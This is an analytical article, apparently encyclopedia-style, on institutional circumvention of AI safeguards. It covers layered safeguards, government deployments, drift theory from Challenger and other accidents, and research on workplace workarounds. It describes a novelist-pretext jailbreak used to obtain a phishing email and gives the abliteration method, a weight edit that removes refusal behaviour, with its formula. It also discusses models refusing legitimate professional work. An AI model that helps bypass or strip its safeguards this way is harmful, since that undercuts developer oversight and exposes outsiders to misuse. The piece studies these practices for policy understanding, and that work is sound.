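# What happens to AI model safeguards when institutional users routinely circumvent them

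## Model safeguards and how institutions get round them

Institutional circumvention of AI safeguards occurs when staff of companies, armed forces or government agencies get an AI model to do what its safeguards would block, without the developer's approval. A safeguard here means anything the developer puts in place to stop a model from giving prohibited help. People who get round safeguards at work often mean no harm. A security engineer may need attack code to test her employer's own network, and an intelligence analyst may need to know how a terrorist group builds its bombs. A model may refuse both requests because an attacker could send the same words. A false refusal is one where the request was legitimate and the user had the authority to make it.

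When a model refuses a request, some users do the work another way, while others reword the request until the model complies. Opinions differ on what happens to safeguards when rewording becomes routine, and almost nobody has measured it directly. Much of the argument therefore rests on older studies of hospitals, armies, factories and office security, where staff have long worked round rules that got in their way. It is uncertain how far those studies apply to AI models.

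### The layers a request passes through

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent much of 2026 in a lawsuit against the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's current name for itself). The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the case in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, real-time detection and a usage policy. It helps to count account enforcement separately, as a fourth layer.

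The first safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of dangerous requests and acceptable replies, until it learns to decline such requests. This behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is copied along with the model.

Developers place classifiers around the model, which are separate, usually smaller models that read requests or answers and flag or block the prohibited ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how developers added classifiers on inputs, outputs and the model's internal activity, so that a harmful request had to get past several systems instead of one. Classifiers can trigger different responses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company can steer the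 reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text a model reads before the user's message) or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026, go instead to Opus 5, which knows less biology.

Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, within which it blocks requests that are probably harmless but closely resemble dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that it would block more harmless work in order to let fewer dangerous requests through.

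Account enforcement applies to the user rather than to a single request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Triggering a block is not in itself a violation, but intentionally bypassing the guardrails is, unless Anthropic has authorized it beforehand. An engineer whose legitimate request trips a classifier has therefore not violated the policy, but she may be in breach if she then rewords the request to get past the block.

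The last layer is the usage terms or, for large customers, a negotiated contract. These work only if the customer chooses to follow them, or if the developer notices a breach and acts on it.

### What remains on a customer's own network

A developer can keep these layers in place when a customer buys the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic sends updates to Fable 5's classifiers to Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as well as to its own platform, though those three may get them later.

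On classified networks, a developer may keep only two of the four layers, the trained refusals and the usage policy. The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out what Anthropic can still do there. The trained behaviour remains, but once the customer has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and can change the behaviour only by training a replacement. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, so it has no practical way to warn or suspend an individual user. The usage policy still applies, but the court called it a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, and Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from somebody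 else.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. This is the company's own account, written the day after it signed the deal, so it shows what the parties agreed but not how the arrangement has worked since. Still, the contrast suggests that secrecy alone does not decide which safeguard layers survive, and that a lot depends on who operates the servers and filters.

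Customers have the most control over a model when they hold its weights outright. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on military questions and separated blank replies from worded refusals. They presumed that the blanks came from runtime filters, which an operator can change or remove much more easily than behaviour trained into the model. A customer with the weights can try to remove the trained behaviour too.

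### Four practices that look alike

Reports of staff "getting round" an AI model may refer to any of four practices, and the differences affect nearly every argument about safeguards.

**A jailbreak by one employee.** A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards without changing the model. Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning that the same added text unlocks many kinds of prohibited answer, while others work for only one or a few prompts. A workplace jailbreak can be simple. For example, a fraud investigator at a bank might ask for a realistic phishing email for staff training. If the model refuses, she might use the pretext that she is a novelist writing a scene about a con artist, and get the email without anyone else at the bank knowing about the pretext.

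**A jailbreak practice that managers tolerate.** Suppose the investigator's novelist story goes into a shared file of opening prompts that get past the model's safeguards. Her team leader has seen the file and says nothing, and new colleagues receive it in their first week. The trick is technically the same, but its use no longer depends on one person's judgement. The bank has in effect adopted a rule about how to use the model, and the developer has never seen that rule.

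Under **an approved exemption**, the developer agrees to loosen safeguards for a named customer or a verified user. Staff may then send the same request that the model refused earlier. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, the court found, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Exemptions can also be in the contract from the start. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis.

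**A model altered so that it no longer refuses.** EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the study by FitzGerald and colleagues, did this to its own military model, which it had built on OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-20b. The technique, called abliteration, starts by running one set of harmful and one set of harmless prompts through the model and averaging the internal activations for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $r$ in the model's internal space that is associated with refusing. Scaled to length one, this becomes $\hat{r}$, and the engineers then change each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's running internal state:

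$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

The new matrix can no longer push the model's state along that direction. EdgeRunner used a software library that searches for how strongly to apply the change at each layer, so the formula is idealized. The altered model answered 69.5% of 221 questions written by US Army veterans, up from 3.0% before the change, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. It still refused 29% of the questions, but a soldier needs no pretext to ask the ones it now answers.

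Only the lone employee's jailbreak and the tolerated practice are circumvention in the strict sense, because in both the safeguard is still in place and the developer has not agreed to its being bypassed. An exemption has the developer's consent. Alteration removes the refusal from the model, so later users have no safeguard to bypass. Alteration may well be more dangerous, depending on who does it, but it raises questions about who holds the weights rather than how staff habits affect a working safeguard.

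### The scale of institutional use

The US military is the largest single example. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the end of August 2026, and that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on it. In September, a senior official told a conference that about half a million people use the platform nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The official also said that the department had roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration began, and that frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

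*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) was published the day after Harper's report, which had repeated the total of 1.7 million users. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total, so the 1.7 million figure was probably out of date by then.

Most of this use is unlikely to trigger a safeguard. The platform handles unclassified work, and a person familiar with its uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is routine and document-heavy, such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The number of users who regularly get refusals must be much smaller than 1.7 million, though no one has published the figure.

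Companies are harder to survey, partly because so much use is unofficial. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Dynamic Business reported that 88% of the employees whose firms gave them AI tools also used personal ones for work. A 2025 MIT study, described in Fortune (2026), found that staff at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions.

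### How common is institutional jailbreaking?

Nobody appears to have published a rate at which employees jailbreak models at work, whether from a staff survey, a study of usage logs or a newspaper investigation. The closest studies measure something else. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examines real conversations to learn what it takes a person to develop a jailbreak, not how often employees use one. According to CNAS, US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. That case came to light as a reported vulnerability, so it provides little evidence about routine office use.

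The closest evidence comes from surveys of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's permission. IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* reports a survey by the security firm Neon Cyber of 227 US knowledge workers who use AI at work, in which 48.3% admitted knowingly breaching a company AI policy. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* covers another survey, in which two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools and 72% believed they understood how to use AI in their jobs better than the teams in charge of governing it. These workers broke their employer's rules, but that doesn't mean they circumvented a developer's safeguards. An accountant can paste a spreadsheet into a banned chatbot, for example, without jailbreaking it.

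Shadow AI could either increase or reduce jailbreaking. People who ignore their own company's policy probably won't feel more bound by a developer's terms. But a worker who meets a refusal can also try a different model, which is often easier than inventing a pretext. The surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* calls prompt manipulation "less of a concern" for the armed forces because military networks already restrict information to cleared personnel. That reasoning applies to leaks of secret information. Cleared personnel could still reword requests that the model has refused.

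Several things make the practice hard to count, and they would remain even if a developer set out to publish a figure:

- A successful jailbreak may leave no flag. A classifier records the attempts it catches, and one that it misses looks in the logs like any other answered question.
- The text does not reveal whether the user's story was true. A real novelist and the bank's fraud investigator could type identical words.
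- Often no single party sees enough. Nearly half of all enterprise AI interactions run through personal accounts, by the estimate of Akamai, a company that sells security services. The employer cannot see those conversations, and the developer may not know that they are work. With Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot see the conversations at all.
- Staff have reason to keep quiet, since admitting to a jailbreak may mean admitting to a breach of terms that could cost them, or their employer, access to the model.

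Even if users rarely jailbreak models, there could be a steady flow of cases. To use an invented rate, if one in a thousand of GenAI.mil's half-million near-daily users jailbroke a model once a month, there would be 500 jailbreaks a month, or about 16 a day.

### Three views

Because there is little data on the practice, people interpret it in three main ways. The first view is that routine circumvention weakens safeguards, because people who repeatedly bypass a rule without visible harm stop treating it as a rule. The second is that workarounds make up for rules that developers wrote for the general public and that do not fit expert work. The third, prominent in the US defence establishment, is that the customer should set the limits. A senior official told Axios that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a developer or to have Claude unexpectedly block them (*Pentagon threatens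 to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

These views differ on how often models refuse legitimate professional work, which rewordings count as jailbreaks, and whether exceptions made for one task spread to others and become official. They also differ on whether approved exemptions could ever cover enough legitimate work to make circumvention unnecessary. They imply different effects on the reliability of safeguards, on developers' incentives to keep refusals strict, and on monitoring data (the logs, flags and feedback that developers use to learn how people use and misuse their models).

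## The view that routine circumvention wears safeguards down

People who think that routine circumvention weakens safeguards argue mostly from accidents in other fields. They say that a group that gets around a rule and sees no harm concludes that the rule was stricter than necessary. The group goes a little further the next time, and eventually its members stop noticing that they are departing from the rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986 with a known fault in its boosters. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

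Nobody appears to have followed a team of AI users through such a process from start to finish, so the case for the view depends on what caused the drift at NASA and elsewhere, and on whether the same causes are present when staff jailbreak a model.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly, although the designers had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center pressed for a redesign, but Thiokol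 did not think the gap would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing it, and five of the next seven flights came back with no sign of damage. Meanwhile, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had opened the joint. In December 1982 they moved the joint into NASA's category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so in March 1983, a week before the next launch, a senior official signed a waiver of that requirement. Two other officials said NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

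Two more O-rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. At its top-level review, NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", although the original design had allowed for none.

In January 1985 the shuttle flew in the coldest weather so far, and soot got past the primary rings. Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, one primary ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and only the damaged backup kept the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, the constraint should have stopped flights until engineers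 had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that the constraint meant presenting data before each flight to show that the latest damage was within "our experience base". He waived it for all seven launches that followed, up to and including Challenger's last.

One of the precautions, a leak test, added to the damage. Technicians checked the seals by blowing air into the joints, and they raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a leaking ring. The higher pressure also made more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Engineers had found only one damaged seal in the joints between booster segments in the first nine flights, but after the increase, more than half of the flights had at least one. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure to be sure that the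 rings had seated properly.

In her book, Vaughan described the decisions as a repeating cycle. A sign of danger appeared, managers formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with the damage accepted in the previous review, rather than with the original design, so the standard could shift a long way without anyone deciding to change it. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

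### Why careful people went along

Vaughan was looking for an organization that had broken its rules, and NASA seemed a typical case, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives, she found that the agency had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. The waivers were part of that procedure. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes her book as showing that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

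Most of the important decisions before the Challenger accident went through NASA's proper channels, with signatures. There was at least one exception. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall should have reported its launch constraint to the next level of management, where officials apparently never learned of it. The general pattern matters for AI because it suggests that careful people can also let safeguards weaken, so an employer couldn't solve the problem just by hiring them.

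Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, explains how careful engineers could misread the evidence. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so NASA's four levels of flight review ratified the engineers' judgement instead of testing it. Staff also felt that they had done everything possible for safety, because they had followed every rule.

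Schedules and budgets mattered too. NASA stopped flights to fix obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay launches to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

The pattern recurred in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and fatally damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) described the decisions about foam as a second case of normalization. Vaughan notes that, unlike the O-ring damage, foam strikes never looked like a safety problem, because NASA had treated damage to the shuttle's heat tiles as routine maintenance from the design stage. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings for years but wrote none about the foam.

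### Drift without a change of belief

In Vaughan's account, engineers gradually came to believe that the damaged joint was safe. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described a drift that can happen without anyone changing their mind about the danger. He pictured staff as moving within a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the firm goes out of business, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the last the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work towards the safety edge. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and they tend to keep those that save time or money.

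Layers of protection can hide this movement. When a system has several defences, breaching one usually has no visible effect because the others still hold. How much risk one person can safely take then depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences, which she may have no way of knowing. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to degenerate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. One of his examples was the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking to save money or time in their own areas, and none of them could see how those decisions combined.

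AI safeguards are layered in the same way. An employee who talks a model out of a refusal may assume that a classifier would have caught anything truly dangerous, while the team running the classifier may assume that the trained refusals still deter most people. This extrapolates from Rasmussen's work, which concerned ferries, roads and industrial plants, but the mechanism requires only several defences and people who cannot see all of them.

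Rasmussen's remedy was to show people where the boundary of safe work lies and let them practise near it. He was sceptical of simply widening the safety margin, because people adapt to wider margins and excessive ones tend to wear away under pressure. By that reasoning, the wide margin around Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would encourage workarounds. But a developer, unlike a ferry company, has a reason to be vague about the boundary, because a precise public account of it would also help attackers.

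Scott Snook, a US Army officer, drew a related idea from a military accident. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators worked for almost two years and found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook blamed what he called practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly departs from written procedure. Units can drift for a long time without trouble if they mostly work apart. Drift becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on each other and each assumes the other still follows the written procedure.

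The equivalent for AI models would be two departments with different habits that start sharing a system. One might treat a model's willingness to answer as a sign that the request is acceptable, while the other has taught its staff a pretext that makes the model answer almost anything. If the second department passes on its results, the first may wrongly assume that the model's safeguards screened the requests. This remains conjecture, since no published case has come to light.

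### How a practice outlasts its inventor

These accounts don't explain how a habit survives when staff leave. In a 2003 paper on organizational corruption, the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand addressed that question by identifying three processes. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* describes these processes with Anand's examples. Institutionalization turns one improper act into a routine. Rationalization gives people a story that makes the routine seem acceptable, and socialization teaches it to newcomers. Ashforth and Anand argued that corruption lasts as a group practice only where all three are present.

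Anand's example is a national pharmacy chain in the United States. The public insurer Medicare wrongly denied about 10% of the chain's claims. An official at the chain decided to submit every tenth claim twice, which avoided both the loss and the trouble of disputing the denials. He told himself that the company was taking only what Medicare owed it. The practice continued long after he had left, and the clerk who typed in the duplicates did it as a routine part of the job, with no idea why.

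Misconduct can become normal without senior people taking part in it. *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?* (Aizawa, 2019), a commentary on the 2003 paper, describes the process as beginning with the organization's leaders. But Ashforth and Anand also wrote, in a passage collected on organism.earth, that leaders who merely ignore or condone misconduct often send employees a clear signal. The team leader in the earlier bank example, who sees a file of jailbreak prompts and says nothing, fits that description.

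Most institutional jailbreaking is probably not corruption, but the three processes do not depend on the practice being wrong. Employees can make a trick routine, justify it and teach it to new colleagues whether it is useful or fraudulent.

### The same steps in a team that jailbreaks a model

The bank's fraud investigators can serve as an example of the full sequence. Their work is legitimate, and they began with a false refusal.

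| Step | What happened at NASA | What might happen at the bank | How much is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exception | A ring erodes, and flights continue | The model refuses to write a phishing email for staff training, so an investigator poses as a novelist | Little: models do refuse legitimate work, and pretexts sometimes succeed |
| No visible harm | The shuttle returns safely | The training goes well and nobody complains | The lack of visible harm is likely, but its effect on the team's beliefs is conjecture |
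| Wider use | Engineers accept deeper erosion | The team uses the pretext for fake login pages, then for malicious code | Conjecture |
| Shared practice | Managers sign waivers | The pretext goes into a shared file | Plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens |
| Training of new staff | Newcomers inherit the accepted risk | New investigators receive the file in their first week | Conjecture |
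| Loss of the rule | Damage within past experience no longer stops a launch | Staff think of the pretext as part of how the model works | The most speculative step |

The last step was incomplete even in NASA's shuttle program, where some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure in one of the booster's main joints could kill the crew, but the flights continued. A bank team could likewise include people who dislike the shared file and use it anyway.

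Who made the rule also matters. NASA's engineers moved away from limits they had set themselves, but a refusal enforces the developer's rule, which the investigators may never have accepted. If they have always seen refusals as a software nuisance, they are closer to the engineers who classed foam damage as maintenance, and they have no earlier respect for the rule to lose. The safeguard could still weaken in practice, because the team would bypass it more often and for more kinds of request, but the team's habits would change more than its beliefs.

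Vaughan's point about obedience fits some members of the team better than others. The investigator who invents the novelist story probably knows that she is getting around a restriction. In this she resembles the pilots in Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, who repeatedly ignored procedures and checklists before a fatal crash in 2014. A colleague who joins two years later and opens the file is following his team's instructions, much as the pharmacy clerk did, and may not know that the developer forbids the workaround. Vaughan also describes newcomers who object at first but give in once they learn the reasoning and hear that "this is the way we do it here".

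NASA documented its waivers, so investigators could later reconstruct each decision. The bank has no comparable record. Its shared file shows which prompts work, but not who accepted the risk, what they considered or where they meant to stop. NASA also held a formal review before each launch, where somebody could have objected. A new prompt can enter the bank's file without a review, so drift there might be faster and harder to trace. This too is an inference from how the two organizations work, and nobody has tested it.

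### Rehberger's application to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. As quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe although they know it is neither. He says they let models take actions with real consequences, most of the time nothing goes wrong, and they gradually reduce human oversight. In his words, organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

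His main concern is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or document. The departure from good practice is therefore trusting the model's output too much. An employee who jailbreaks a model does nearly the opposite, overruling it because she thinks it is too cautious. The essay supports the general claim that AI users may read a lack of visible failures as proof of safety, but it provides little evidence that employees who bypass refusals will go on to bypass more of them.

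### How much a record of disasters can prove

Critics can object that hindsight makes drift look more obvious than it was. After an accident, investigators know which of the many small departures mattered and can arrange them into a story that leads to disaster. The theorists of drift recognized this problem. Rasmussen observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one while following normal practice. Vaughan wrote that the O-ring damage did not look like a danger signal at the time, because some part of the shuttle had a problem on every mission.

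This objection is weaker for Challenger because of the written record. Thiokol calculated the limit of 0.090 inches before it found erosion of 0.171 inches, and Marshall's engineers called the joint design unacceptable years before the accident. Anyone with those figures could see that the damage had passed the limit without knowing about the disaster. A team that jailbreaks a model usually has no such numerical limit. Unless it writes down in advance which requests it will and will not push through, later observers could describe almost any growth in its use of the model as drift.

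The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Researchers study Challenger and the Black Hawks because people died. Organizations that drifted for years without an accident, or noticed and corrected themselves, rarely attract the same attention. Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know less about slides that people have reversed. Knowing how often drift came before disasters is not enough to show that it makes them more likely, because that also depends on how common drift is everywhere else:

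$$\frac{P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{drift})}{P(\text{disaster})}=\frac{P(\text{drift}\mid\text{disaster})}{P(\text{drift})}$$

Suppose that drift preceded 95% of disasters, but that 95% of all organizations drift. A company that drifts would then be no more likely than average to have a disaster. Rasmussen's remark that people almost never follow rules to the letter suggests that some drift is close to universal. Studies of hospitals and office security also describe widespread workarounds, many of which staff regard as improvements. The accident cases are good evidence that drift can lead to disaster, and they show how it does so, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

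The view's warning against learning from a run of good luck is better supported. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a catastrophe. If every flight had carried the same independent risk $p$, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been $(1-p)^{24}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.12. By the usual statistical standard, then, the record could not rule out a risk of nearly one in eight per flight.

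A jailbreaking team may learn even less from its experience. When an O-ring fails, the organization loses its own spacecraft, but if a convincing phishing email leaks from the bank's training folder, the victims may be strangers, and the fraud team may never hear about them. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the team would learn of only 1% of the harm it caused. A thousand jailbreaks with no known harm would then be compatible, by the same standard, with harm in about 30% of them. The team could not tell from its own experience whether harm was common or rare.

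The contrast with NASA is only partial, because the people who accepted the O-ring risk were not on board. John Young, the head of NASA's astronaut office, called the O-ring "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". After the accident, though, NASA moved or retired the managers involved. Staff who bypass a refusal may face no such consequence when the harm falls on outsiders. Ashforth and Anand saw the same danger in corrupt groups, whose otherwise ethical members favour the group at outsiders' expense.

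The difference between an O-ring and a refusal also gives critics of this view their best argument. Every eroded O-ring was physically damaged, even when the shuttle came home safely. When an authorized investigator bypasses a refusal to get a phishing email written for a training course, there may be no damage, because the safeguard was there to stop criminals and she is not one. She would then be right to conclude that her bypass was harmless. The accident cases apply only if harmless bypasses can lead to harmful ones. For example, the prompt might leak to someone outside the bank, or a colleague might get used to using it and try it on a request he has no authority to make.

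## The view that workarounds repair rules that do not fit the work

The fraud investigator who poses as a novelist has a legitimate task, the authority to do it and no wish to harm anyone. People who see workarounds as repairs start from cases like hers. They argue that when competent, well-meaning staff keep getting around a control, its designers have probably misjudged the work, and that the employer should examine the control before looking for someone to punish.

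In *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill reviewed 254 publications on why people break rules at work. One of his main distinctions is between people who break rules for their own gain and people who do it to help a colleague or get the job done. He writes that managers often assume that rule breakers are selfish and punish them, although discipline is often ineffective.

Sometimes nobody could do the job without breaking the rule. *Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) retells the case of British Rail's shunters, who coupled wagons together in the 1990s. The regulations barred them from standing between two wagons while either was moving. But many wagons had couplings too short to connect when the buffers were fully extended, so the best way to join them was to stand in the gap while the wagons eased together. Catino argues that such violations are inevitable, and that supervisors tolerate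 them until something goes wrong. Some shunters died in accidents that he attributes to slips and moments of distraction rather than to the violation itself, although the violation put the men where a slip could kill them.

### Barcodes at the bedside

The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals that use barcodes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the drug and then the patient's wristband, and a computer sounds or displays an alert if either doesn't match the doctor's orders.

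For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff and managers, and attended meetings about the system. They also took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from four hospitals, covering 307,698 drug administrations.

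The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient's barcode. In one, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they added or changed a step. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, scanners and their own belt rings so they could scan them without going to the bed. Some muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

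Koppel and colleagues traced these practices to 31 probable causes, most of them outside the nurse's control:

| Kind of cause | Number of causes | Example | Types of workaround linked to it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies | 15 |
| Task | 3 | Scanning is slower than other methods | 14 |
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends tablets that do not match the ordered dose | 15 |
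| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep or under sterile drapes | 7 |
| Surroundings | 3 | The wireless network does not reach the room | 7 |

Some barcodes would not scan because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

Nurses could also officially override the system and record a drug without a confirming scan if they gave a reason. They did this for 10.3% of drug administrations, and they overrode the check on the patient's identity 4.2% of the time. In more than nine in ten of the drug overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode was missing, unreadable or would not scan. These are the nurses' own explanations, which the researchers took from the logs. The percentages don't measure how common workarounds were, because scanning a copied wristband on a doorjamb produces no override.

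Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds. They did not measure harm, and they acknowledged that a given workaround might be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. The control certainly did some good, since in one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led a nurse to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert. A nurse who scans a barcode on the doorjamb gives up part of that protection.

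Later evidence from the Netherlands makes the workarounds look riskier. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. The same research project found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. This doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a hectic shift could cause both. But it makes it hard to argue that nurses' workarounds were generally as safe as the procedure they replaced.

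### Passwords on sticky notes

Passwords are a closer parallel to AI safeguards than barcode scanning is, because a password protects people the nurse may never meet, while scanning protects the patient in front of her. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They saw whole hospital units sharing one password, taped to the device it unlocked. Emergency supply rooms had the door code written on the door so that a forgotten code would not keep a clinician from the supplies.

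Some hospitals installed sensors that logged users out when they walked away. At one, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another hospital, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. A doctor whose dictation system logged him out after five minutes estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in.

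Koppel and colleagues concluded that workarounds to computer security were the norm in these workplaces, and that staff often taught them as correct practice. They described dozens of workarounds but did not count how often people used each one. Some of their cases fit the repair view badly. A hospital technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake patient reports. Another doctor could not find a drug in the computer's list and typed the order into a free-text box, assuming somebody would read it. Nobody saw the order, and the patient lost half his stomach. That doctor was competent in medicine and meant well, but he misunderstood what the computer would do with his message.

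### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers an explanation of why employees who accept the need for a security rule still break it. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about when they followed security policy and when they didn't. Their decisions depended mainly on how much of a burden compliance would be for them personally and what they would get from it. The paper proposes that each worker has a limited amount of effort to give to security. She complies until the demands have used it up, and after that her compliance declines.

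In simplified form, a worker goes on complying as long as

$$\sum_i (c_i - b_i) \le B$$

where $c_i$ is the effort that rule $i$ costs her, $b_i$ is the benefit she sees in it for herself, and $B$ is the total burden she will accept. All the rules draw on the same $B$. A pointless monthly password change can therefore exhaust the patience that she would have needed for encrypting a customer file. Beautement and colleagues advised employers to spend the budget where compliance matters most. Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is or how much it varies between people, so the formula is a way of thinking about the problem rather than a tool for prediction.

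If the idea carries over to AI models, false refusals make employees less willing to comply with safeguards. A refusal mostly protects strangers from misuse by other people, so the employee sees almost no benefit to herself and bears nearly all the inconvenience. After a model refuses ten harmless questions, she may no longer have the patience to stop and think when it refuses an eleventh. Nobody appears to have tested this on users of AI models.

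### Shadow security

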